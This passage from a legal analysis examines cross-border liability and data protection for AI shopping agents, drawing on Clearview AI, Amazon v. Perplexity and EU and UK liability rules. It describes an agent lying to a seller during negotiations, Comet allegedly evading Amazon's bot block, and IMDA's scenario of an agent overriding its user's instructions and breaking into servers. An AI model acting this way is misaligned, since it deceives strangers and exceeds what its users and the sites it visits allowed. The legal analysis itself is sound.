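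The regulation does not apply to an individual acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. The EU's highest court reads this exemption narrowly. It refused to apply the equivalent exemption in an earlier law in 2003, to a Swedish churchgoer who had described her fellow parish workers on a public home page, and again in 2014, to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. According to the regulation's preamble, companies that provide the means for personal processing remain covered even when the user is exempt.

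### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a Delaware company, sells police forces and security agencies a search engine for faces. The Upper Tribunal described how it works in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview's software visits public websites and copies the photographs it finds, along with the page address, any caption, and the name and description on a linked social-media profile. It discards pictures without faces, converts each remaining face into a set of numbers and stores similar faces close together. A client uploads a photograph and receives the nearest matches from tens of billions of images. The scrapers do not access password-protected pages. Clearview's own general crawler obeys files in which site owners ask search engines to stay out, but some of its contractors' scrapers ignore them.

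In May 2021 privacy groups jointly challenged Clearview with complaints in five countries, as Euronews reported in *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021). A company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the data-protection authority of that country. Clearview has none, so each country's authority decided for itself.

| Authority | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
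| Hamburg | January 2021 | Delete one complainant's facial data; no fine |
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million; stop collecting and delete |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million (about €9 million); stop collecting and delete |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million; stop collecting and delete |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million; stop collecting and delete; another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
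| Austria | May 2023 | Delete one complainant's data; no fine |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million; up to €5.1 million more for not complying |

Excluding the possible additional Dutch penalty, these penalties total nearly €105 million. There is no public record of Clearview paying any of it. The company responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. It is probably right about enforcement, for the same reason that Ofcom struggles to collect from 4chan. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and finds that they are working badly.

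The British fine led to a long dispute over jurisdiction. A few British clients had tried Clearview's service, running 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020, but by the time of the fine the company had no presence in Britain and served only foreign clients. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the British regulator's decisions, ruled for Clearview. It accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring people in Britain, but held that the law did not cover work done for foreign police and security agencies.

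The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, holding that monitoring includes automatically collecting and sorting data for possible profiling later, even if no human watches anyone. It also held that a company's processing can be "related to" monitoring that somebody else carries out, so what Clearview's clients do with the search results can bring Clearview under British law. A private company generally does not share a foreign state's immunity just because it sells that state a service (Clifford Chance, *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring*, 2025).

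The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the rules, but in December 2025 it let the company appeal first (ICO, 2025, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*). The Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Deleting only British faces would be hard because, by Clearview's estimate, about 2 per cent of its images carried location data in January 2022, whereas Yahoo could locate most of its French visitors.

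A good reason to read "monitoring" broadly is that a person in Leeds whose face is in the database loses much the same privacy whether the searches come from Leeds or Panama. A test based on which customers the company targets would miss this. However, the broad reading does not give the regulator any assets to seize.

However, a fine can go unpaid even when the company has assets within the regulator's reach. Ireland's data-protection authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, or 0.4 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish fine* (2026). That is a smaller share than Ofcom has collected. Irish fines become payable only when a court confirms them, and the companies appeal. Google and Meta have large Irish subsidiaries and will have to pay if they lose. Even if a British court confirmed Clearview's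 fine, however, the regulator would still need an American court's help to collect it.

Authorities have had more effect when the people or assets involved were within their reach. Sweden fined its own police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview. In the United States, where Clearview has assets, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement in March 2025 that gives people in the database a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A criminal case could put the managers at risk of arrest if they travel to Europe, as Klyushin was on his ski trip.

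### Public pages and hiQ v. LinkedIn

In the United States, disputes about scraping have centred on a hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information. A victim with at least $5,000 in losses can also sue.

hiQ, a small analytics company, copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were about to leave their jobs. In 2017 LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ asked a Californian court to declare the scraping lawful. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider. It reasoned that "without authorization" makes sense only where a site has a gate, such as a password. Anyone may open a public page, so a letter from the owner does not turn opening it into hacking.

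hiQ still lost. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the next month it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. The case is often cited as permission to scrape, but it settled only the hacking question, and only for pages without a login.

The Act can help foreign websites too, because it protects a computer abroad if the computer's use affects American commerce. Ryanair, an Irish airline, sued the travel group Booking under the Act in Delaware, because Booking sold Ryanair flights through other companies that obtained them from Ryanair's website. A jury found for Ryanair in 2024, but in January 2025 the judge set the verdict aside because the airline had not proved $5,000 in losses. A website owner in Japan or Germany could likewise sue the lens agent's Californian provider in an American court, and would not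 have to enforce a foreign judgment there. But a claim over a single errand would probably fail the loss requirement.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Shopping agents use pages that require a login, where hiQ does not protect them. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a Comet user asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The Assistant can use the customer's Amazon account to search for, compare and buy products.

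Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents could not enter its store. Amazon mainly complained that Comet did not identify the agent in the information a browser sends to a site, so Amazon could not tell it from a human shopper and block it. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself. On 31 October, Amazon sent a final demand accusing Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate openly (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). It sued in November under the CFAA and a similar Californian statute.

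Perplexity said publicly that an assistant has the same permissions as the person it works for. In court, it compared its Comet browser to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout, and argued that no one accuses Apple of entering Amazon's computers when this happens. It also argued that any intent belonged to the user because software has none. Amazon replied that Safari does not navigate a shop by itself, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant at each step.

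The customer had given the agent permission to use the account, but Amazon had refused it permission to use the site. Kerr's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026) puts this conflict at the centre of the case. An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. Power let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place, using access that Facebook's users had given it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the ruling as meaning that a site can revoke a third party's access even if users shared their passwords, and that a third party who carries on after a written demand to stop is breaking the law. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but still needs the bank's consent to enter the bank.

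Judge Maxine Chesney followed that approach in March 2026. She thought it was a close case, but found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Her injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected pages and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, as eWeek reported in *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order eight days later.

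On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction, without deciding which permission prevails. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for three judges that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the browser on the customer's machine had requested the pages and Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's. Amazon's own expert had conceded that there were no direct requests, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. The court reasoned that the Assistant could not be the one accessing the computers either, since the statute punishes persons and the Assistant is a tool, which left only the customer. It said *Power Ventures* did not prevent this conclusion, because that decision had assumed access without discussing it. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make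 ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms of entry, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, this time relying more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling is limited to the facts then before the court, so evidence of a direct connection could reopen the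 hacking claim.

The decision rests on a rather thin distinction, because a provider can control an agent just as closely whether its requests leave from the customer's laptop or the provider's data centre. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) concludes that providers should avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit. The lens agent has such connections because it runs on servers in Ireland. If it had used an account on an American shop after the shop told the provider to stop, *Power Ventures* would be the closer precedent, and the shop's refusal would probably outweigh the user's consent.

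The ruling could also expose users to liability. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user must answer for any unauthorised access, though the intent requirement should protect users who did not know what the agent was doing. Courts elsewhere may ask a different question. English law treats access as unauthorised unless someone entitled to control access to the data has consented. An English court would therefore have to decide whether the customer or the shop is entitled to control access, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided.

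### What the site's terms can do

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate its store through its terms of service. Amazon began doing so openly in September. Customers who sent Meta's new assistant, Muse, to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Those conditions bind the customer, so to hold the company behind the agent liable, a site must show that the company also agreed to them or bring another claim, such as interference with its contracts.

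Contract terms are useful against foreign scrapers because they bind anyone who accepts them, wherever that person lives, and usually specify which court and law apply. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that Ryanair could use its terms to restrict scraping by a Dutch price-comparison site, even if no copyright or database right protected Ryanair's flight data. The Dutch company had ticked a box to accept the terms. A judgment for breach is also easier to enforce abroad than a regulator's fine.

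A website's terms bind a scraper only if there is an agreement. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, in California. In January 2024, Meta lost on the pages Bright Data had collected without logging in. The judge read Meta's terms as governing people who use Facebook and Instagram through an account, and treated a logged-out scraper as a visitor the terms did not cover. Under the reasoning in *Cairo*, a provider whose agent returns to the same site every day is more likely to be bound by its terms than one whose agent came once.

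A site can also block the agent without going to court. Blocking works equally well whether the provider is in California or in a country with no treaties. But the site must be able to recognise the agent, which is why Amazon is so concerned about agents that disguise themselves.

### Listings from twelve countries

Suppose the listings were public and the twelve countries included Germany, Brazil and Australia. The hacking claim is then weak under *hiQ*, and the contract claim is weak if the agent never logged in. Data protection claims remain, because private sellers' listings often give a name, a town and a telephone number.

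The user in Toronto is almost certainly exempt from the GDPR, because shopping for a camera lens is a purely personal activity and the exemption has no fixed limit on volume. The lack of a limit made more sense when individuals could collect only small amounts of data. With an agent, a private person can assemble the kind of file that once required a data broker, and may stay exempt as long as the purpose is personal and the file stays private. The Swedish churchgoer's case suggests that the user would lose the exemption by publishing a list of supposedly dishonest sellers.

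Whether the provider is a controller depends on who decided why and how to process the sellers' data. The user decided why, in a one-sentence instruction. The provider's design and the agent's choices during the task determined which sites the agent visited, what it copied and how long it kept the copies. The provider could argue that it is only a processor following instructions, or not even a processor, since nobody holds a browser's maker responsible for the pages people read. This argument is fair for software on the user's own machine but much weaker for a hosted agent that picks its own sources.

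The EU's highest court has interpreted "controller" broadly. In 2014 it held that Google is a controller of the personal data on pages it indexes, although it gathers the data indiscriminately and does not control the pages. In 2018 it held that the operator of a Facebook page shares responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data, even though the operator saw only anonymous statistics. By that reasoning, an AI agent's user and its provider would probably be joint controllers. The user would still be exempt, so the provider would bear the duties. That is the better result, because if the provider were only the processor for an exempt user, no one would owe the sellers most of the GDPR's protections. European courts do not seem to have ruled on this for an AI agent yet.

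Even as a controller, the Californian provider may fall outside article 3. Renting servers in Ireland does not by itself create an establishment there, though an Irish host has its own duties as a processor. If the provider has an Irish subsidiary that sells the agent to Europeans, it has an establishment, but a task the agent does for someone in Toronto has little to do with that subsidiary's work. The rule on offering services doesn't apply either, since the provider offered its service to the buyer in Canada, not to the seller in Germany.

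Whether this counts as monitoring depends mostly on what the provider does with the data afterwards. It is hard to call it monitoring if the agent reads a listing, notes the price and discards the rest. But if the provider keeps listings from millions of errands and uses them to score each seller's reliability, that looks much like the collection and later profiling that the Upper Tribunal described. A German seller's rights against a Californian company may therefore depend on a data retention setting that neither the seller nor the user can see.

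Other countries require less of a connection. Brazil's data-protection law covers data collected from a person who is in Brazil at the time, even if the provider doesn't target or monitor people there, so it applies as soon as the agent copies the name of a seller in Brazil. Australia's privacy law requires a company to carry on business there. In May 2023 an Australian tribunal found that Clearview did so because its software took images from servers in Australia, and an agent that scrapes Australian sites all day might meet the same test. But in August 2024 Australia's privacy commissioner decided not to spend more resources pursuing Clearview, which had collected billions of images of faces. A regulator that stops pursuing a case of that size is unlikely to act over a few names copied from lens listings.

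### When the agent works for a business

If a camera dealer in Toronto sends the same agent on the same errand, the personal exemption does not apply. The dealer is a controller because it decides why the agent collects the data, and it is subject to Canada's privacy law, which covers commercial activity. The GDPR applies only if the dealer also falls within article 3, and a shop that sells only to Canadians and keeps no profiles of European sellers probably does not.

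A dealer in Munich, by contrast, has an establishment in the EU, so the GDPR covers everything the agent collects for it, including data about sellers in Brazil. The provider is more likely to be a processor, under a written contract that limits what it may do with the data. It would become a controller if it reused the listings for its own purposes, such as training a model.

The Munich dealer must also tell people that it holds their data, normally within a month, and no later than its first message if it uses the data to contact them. Each time the agent writes to a private seller about a lens, it would have to say who the dealer is, where it found the seller's details and what it wants them for. If it didn't, the Bavarian authority could fine the dealer, whose shop and bank account are in Munich.

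## 2020–2026: Which law decides who pays for harm

A fine from the Bavarian authority goes to the state, so a seller who has lost money because of an agent has to sue to recover it. If she has no contract with the user or the provider, her claim will usually be in tort. National tort laws differ widely on which losses can be recovered and who is liable for harm caused by a machine, so the outcome can depend on which country's law applies.

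Suppose one of the 400 messages goes to a woman in Hamburg who has advertised a rare prototype lens for €22,000. While haggling, the agent falsely tells her that the lens is a known replica worth about €2,000. She believes it, sells the lens to a neighbour for €2,000, and learns a month later that it was genuine. The message cost her €20,000, and nobody in Toronto or California ever saw it.

### How a court picks the law

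EU courts choose the law for most non-contractual claims under the Rome II Regulation, which has applied since January 2009 and which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The chosen law can be that of a country outside the EU. Under article 4, it is normally the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted. If the claimant and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court may depart from both rules if the case has a manifestly closer connection with another country, for example because the parties already had a contract under its law.

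Under article 4 of Rome II, German law governs the seller's claim against the user, because she gave up the lens for too little in Germany. It does not matter that the agent ran in Ireland. Rome II's separate article on false statements in negotiations gives the same result, because it applies the law that would have governed the contract, which for a sale of goods is normally the law of the seller's country. Purely financial losses are not always so easy to locate. In a 2016 case about jurisdiction, the EU's highest court held that damage does not occur in a country merely because the claimant's bank account is there.

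The usual justification for the place-of-damage rule is that people can generally foresee where they might cause harm, while victims can rely on the law around them. The Toronto user did not foresee causing harm in Hamburg. That weakens the justification, but it doesn't support applying Ontario law, because the seller had even less reason to think about that law.

Article 5 has a separate rule for product claims. Unless both sides live in the same country, the court applies the law of the first country on this list where the maker markets the product: the victim's home country, the country where the product was acquired, and the country where the damage occurred. A maker that could not reasonably have foreseen sales of such a product in that country can insist on the law of its own home country.

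If the California provider offers its agent only in North America, the first step does not apply and the second points to the law of Ontario, where the user signed up. The seller would then have to argue two claims over the same message, one against the user under German law and one against the provider under Ontario law. This result is uncertain because lawyers disagree about whether the second step covers a product that someone other than the victim acquired, and the court could still find a manifestly closer connection with Germany. French, Spanish and Dutch courts might reach another result because they apply a 1973 Hague convention to product claims.

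Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy. If the agent had told other collectors that the seller dealt in fakes, a German court would apply Germany's own choice-of-law rule. Under that rule, the law of the place where the defendant acted applies unless the claimant asks for the law of the place where the harm occurred.

Article 16 lets a court apply a rule of its own country, whatever law Rome II selects, if the rule is important enough to the public interest. The EU's highest court reads this narrowly. In 2024 it considered a claim by Bulgarian parents over a death in a road accident in Germany, where compensation for grief was harder to get than in Bulgaria. It ruled that Bulgarian judges could use their own rule only if it protected an essential public interest that German law could not protect. A court therefore probably cannot use article 16 merely because its own country is tougher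 on AI.

Each American state chooses its own rule for deciding which law applies. About ten states still apply the law of the place of injury. Many more apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, weighing where the injury and the conduct happened and where the parties live. California courts compare the policies behind the competing laws and, if both places have a real interest in the case, apply the law of the place whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. This lets judges avoid silly results, but a seller from Hamburg who sued in San Francisco could not be sure beforehand which law would apply.

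### The European Parliament's rule for AI

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation on liability for AI and attached a draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, so victims would not have had to prove fault. It capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. Operators of other systems would have had to pay unless they could show they were not at fault.

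The draft also had its own rule on territory, which would have taken precedence over Rome II and covered only harm that an AI system caused within the EU. Jan von Hein, a German scholar of private international law, considered this a step backwards because the draft left out options that Rome II provides. Rome II lets a court apply the law of the country where both parties live, or of a country with a closer connection to the case, and often lets the parties choose the law. For lower-risk systems, the draft also took the basis of liability from EU law but the amount of compensation and the time limit for suing from national law. Von Hein expected this to cause trouble when the two did not fit together. The draft's preamble did not mention Rome II, and von Hein wondered whether members of Parliament knew about it.

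The territorial limit would have produced odd gaps. If a dealer in Munich used an agent that harmed a seller in São Paulo, the new rules would not have applied, even if the seller sued in Munich. But a victim in Hamburg could have relied on the EU's rules against any operator, without the risk that Ontario law would apply because someone else had bought the software there. Von Hein's critique somewhat understates this advantage of the draft.

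Parliament can ask for a law, but only the Commission can propose one. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead, one on AI liability and one on defective products. Henckel (2023), in *Issues of conflicting laws*, describes the first as a response to Parliament's call and notes that the AI Act, then also a proposal, dealt with neither liability nor private international law. Member states write directives into their national laws, so courts would still have used Rome II to decide which national law applied.

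The proposed AI Liability Directive would have left national law to define fault and made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant who relies on fault still has to prove it under whichever national law applies.

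### Software as a product

The other proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts deciding this must consider any ability to keep learning after release and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability through its terms of service, and it is also liable for defects that its updates introduce while it controls the software. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

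The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the rules ease this burden. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

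These rules compensate only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Property and data in professional use are excluded. Financial loss is covered only if it results from one of the covered harms. If the agent had sent the Hamburg seller a file that wiped her family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them. She cannot claim the €20,000 under these rules, because the false message did not injure her or damage the lens.

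Manufacturers outside the EU are liable too, but a claimant may have trouble suing them, so the directive adds defendants inside the EU. The importer is liable, and so is any authorised representative, a person in the EU with the manufacturer's written mandate. If there is neither, the business that stores, packs or dispatches the goods (the fulfilment service provider) is liable. If a claimant cannot identify any of these, a distributor must name one, or its own supplier, within a month or be liable itself. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that leads consumers to think it is the seller or controls the seller.

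This chain works better for physical goods than for AI agents. When a person in Munich subscribes to an agent on a Californian company's website, there may be no importer, warehouse or distributor between them. Unless the company has a European subsidiary or representative, the claimant must again pursue a defendant in California.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the directive, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market from that date. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des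 Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the law had passed that week. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

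A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a state is late to transpose it, courts there will keep applying the old product statute, interpreting it in line with the directive where the statute's wording allows. Someone who loses out because of the delay may have to sue the state. For a while, a person harmed by an agent in Vienna may therefore have a weaker claim than one harmed in Munich.

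A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it. This difference could matter a lot for AI agents, whose makers often learn what the agents can do only after releasing them.

### One false message under three laws

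Under Rome II, German law governs the Hamburg seller's claim against the user. Its general tort rules do not favour her, because they protect specific interests such as health and property. Someone who loses only money must usually show that the defendant either broke a law meant to protect people like her or harmed her on purpose in a way that offends good morals, and nobody here wanted to harm the seller.

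She has a better claim because the agent was negotiating. German law imposes duties on people who negotiate a contract, even if they never conclude one, and a breach can make them liable for purely financial loss. The defendant then has to disprove fault. The user would reply that asking for lenses did not encourage the agent to lie about them. Negotiators are responsible for what the people helping them do, but German lawyers disagree about whether to extend that rule to software. The court might also reduce her compensation because she took a buyer's word about the price. The provider was not negotiating for itself, so she would have hardly any claim against it under German law.

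If the seller lived in Leeds, an English court would apply English law. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, explains how that law treats AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, published the statement in July 2026 and concluded that England needs no special AI liability law. The statement does not bind courts, but Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* (2026) points out that they have often cited the taskforce's earlier work on digital assets.

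According to the taskforce, an employer's automatic liability for an employee has no equivalent for AI, because there is no person whose wrong the employer could answer for (summarised in Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). Developers and deployers can still be liable for their own carelessness. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), they cannot escape liability by showing that the system acted autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the taskforce's statement as making a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Britain's strict product liability does not cover pure software (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026).

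None of this gets the Leeds seller her money. English negligence law also generally excludes purely financial loss. The main exception is for someone who took responsibility for a statement on which the claimant reasonably relied, and a stranger trying to buy a lens cheaply does not normally take responsibility for valuing it. The seller would have had a much stronger claim if the agent had succeeded in buying the lens for the user. A 1967 statute would then have applied, under which a party to a contract must pay for a false statement that led the other side to agree, unless that party had reasonable grounds to believe it.

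California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, including the provider, from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 creates no new claim, so the seller would still need to sue under an existing type of claim.

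Her best-fitting claim is negligent misrepresentation, which covers purely financial loss. She would have to prove that the defendant made a false statement without reasonable grounds, intending her to rely on it, and that her reliance was justified. The user and the provider can each argue that they made no statement and did not intend her to rely on one. AB 316 stops them from blaming the agent, but she would still have to prove intention. Ordinary negligence does not require intention, but California courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases unless the parties had a special relationship.

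All three laws would treat her better if the agent had damaged something. They differ mostly in their exceptions, and Germany's helps her most because it covers failed negotiations. If she won there, she could probably collect from the user. Canadian courts generally enforce a foreign judgment if the foreign court had a real and substantial connection with the dispute, so a user who ignores a letter from a court in Hamburg is taking a risk. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Canada enforced a Florida judgment against Ontario residents who had sold a building lot there for US$8,000 and stopped defending a lawsuit about it. By then they owed about C$800,000.

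### Relying on lawsuits in the United States

In the autumn of 2026 these gaps became a political issue in Washington. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks preferred existing liability law to new rules. Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that he also refused to let the government shield AI companies from liability.

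There is a reasonable case for this. A regulator has to predict what agents will do wrong, while a court can rule after the harm has happened. A company also knows more about its product than any regulator does, and expecting to pay for harm gives it a reason to use that knowledge. But the threat of a lawsuit only works if a plaintiff could win. Legal experts told Bloomberg that the intent requirement of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is hard to meet when an agent acts on its own, and that it is unclear whether the model's maker or the business using it is to blame. Gabriel Weil, a law professor in Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and leave nobody liable.

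Members of Congress have proposed different ways to fill the gap. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they don't take reasonable steps to limit their models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. An earlier bill, from 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*, the grounds for suing would include defective design and failure to warn, and state attorneys general could sue as well as private claimants. The bill's text would also require foreign AI providers to register, which would give American claimants something like the local representatives that EU law requires. California has sued OpenAI over a break-in by the company's agents, and the case will show how far existing law can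 go.

These bills matter to people outside the United States because so many providers are American. A Hamburg seller who sued a Californian provider in California would not need to have the judgment recognised abroad, but she would first have to persuade the court to apply a law that helps her.

### When everyone was careful

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, examines the case that fault-based law handles worst. IMDA convened more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and industry, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They tested the law on a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight and tells it to check with her before doing anything sensitive. The agent needs her details from a document held by a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance. Because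 Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, the agent breaks into the company's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, which thieves use to steal identities.

To win in negligence, the victims need a defendant who owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Every step is difficult. Alice's provider had no relationship with the cloud company's other customers, and a duty to them would come close to a duty to everyone. The provider may have tested the agent properly, and Alice gave sensible instructions. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it registered those instructions and overrode them, but such reasoning does not always show why a model acted. The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everybody took reasonable care.

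The members disagreed about foreseeability. The law usually requires a defendant to foresee the type of harm, but not how it comes about. A company with a trading agent should foresee that somebody may lose money, even if it never imagined that the agent would steal from other accounts. Some members went further and argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted that risk. Others thought that foreseeing "something unexpected" was too vague to limit liability. On either view, it would be hard to call the Hamburg message unforeseeable, since people have known for years that language models produce confident-sounding falsehoods. The seller's obstacle is that her loss was purely financial.

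Strict liability would spare victims most of this argument. In one version the group considered, a designated company would pay the victim first and later recover shares from the other companies. Critics in the group worried about open-ended liability, since an agent's mistakes can spread much further than a faulty appliance's. They also objected that a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one. Others replied that the careful developer had still released something it knew to be unpredictable. Most members thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases, though they conceded that consumers would struggle to prove their claims. Companies that would bear strict liability were represented in the group, which may have made it more cautious, but the paper presents both sides fairly.

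### User, deployer or provider

Users start the agent, receive whatever it buys, and can limit its spending and the accounts it may enter. If they never had to pay for its mistakes, some would give it unlimited access and stop checking what it does. This is the best argument for making users liable, and it works well for harm that comes from a reckless instruction. It works badly for the lens message, because to catch it the user would have had to read 400 messages, some in Portuguese, before the agent sent them, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Providers' terms often make users responsible for everything the agent does. Those terms may decide whether the user or the provider ultimately pays, but they cannot take away a stranger's claim against the provider.

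A business that deploys an agent has more control than a consumer. It chooses the task and the permissions, and can keep a human in charge of risky steps. It also earns money from the arrangement and usually has insurance. But it can't inspect the model, so a camera shop with two employees would pay for a flaw that only a company on another continent could have found or fixed. The Toronto errand also involves no such business.

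That leaves the provider, which designs the agent, sees problems across millions of errands, and can spread the cost of accidents over its customers. A stranger can also find and sue a known company more easily than an anonymous user. The main objection is that the provider would be insuring the whole world against a product with no fixed purpose, under whatever law applied where the damage occurred, and might respond by withdrawing from countries with generous courts. If the provider licenses its model from another company, that company also has part of the control. The UK taskforce thinks that makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026).

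In *Science* in 2023, Daniel Gervais and John Nay suggested giving an agent its own legal form, such as a company that it runs. Victims would then have a definite defendant even if no human directed the agent. The danger is that people would put risky agents into companies with no money. A company with €100 is a worse defendant than the Toronto user, so the idea only helps victims if the law also requires insurance or capital that a court abroad can reach.

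The provider is the strongest candidate to compensate strangers such as the Hamburg seller, with a right to recover from a user or deployer who misused the agent. The seller cannot find out whether the fault lay in the instruction, the design or the model, but the provider has the logs. The objection about scale is a good reason to limit this liability, by amount or by type of loss. IMDA's group considered both a cap and a limit on how many steps may separate the agent from the harm. Neither objection to provider liability is a reason for the seller to bear the loss instead.

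### Harm from several agents

Suppose the lens agent got its valuation from another agent, run by a Brazilian company. The seller now has another possible defendant, and she can't tell whether the valuation agent gave a false valuation or the lens agent misreported its answer.

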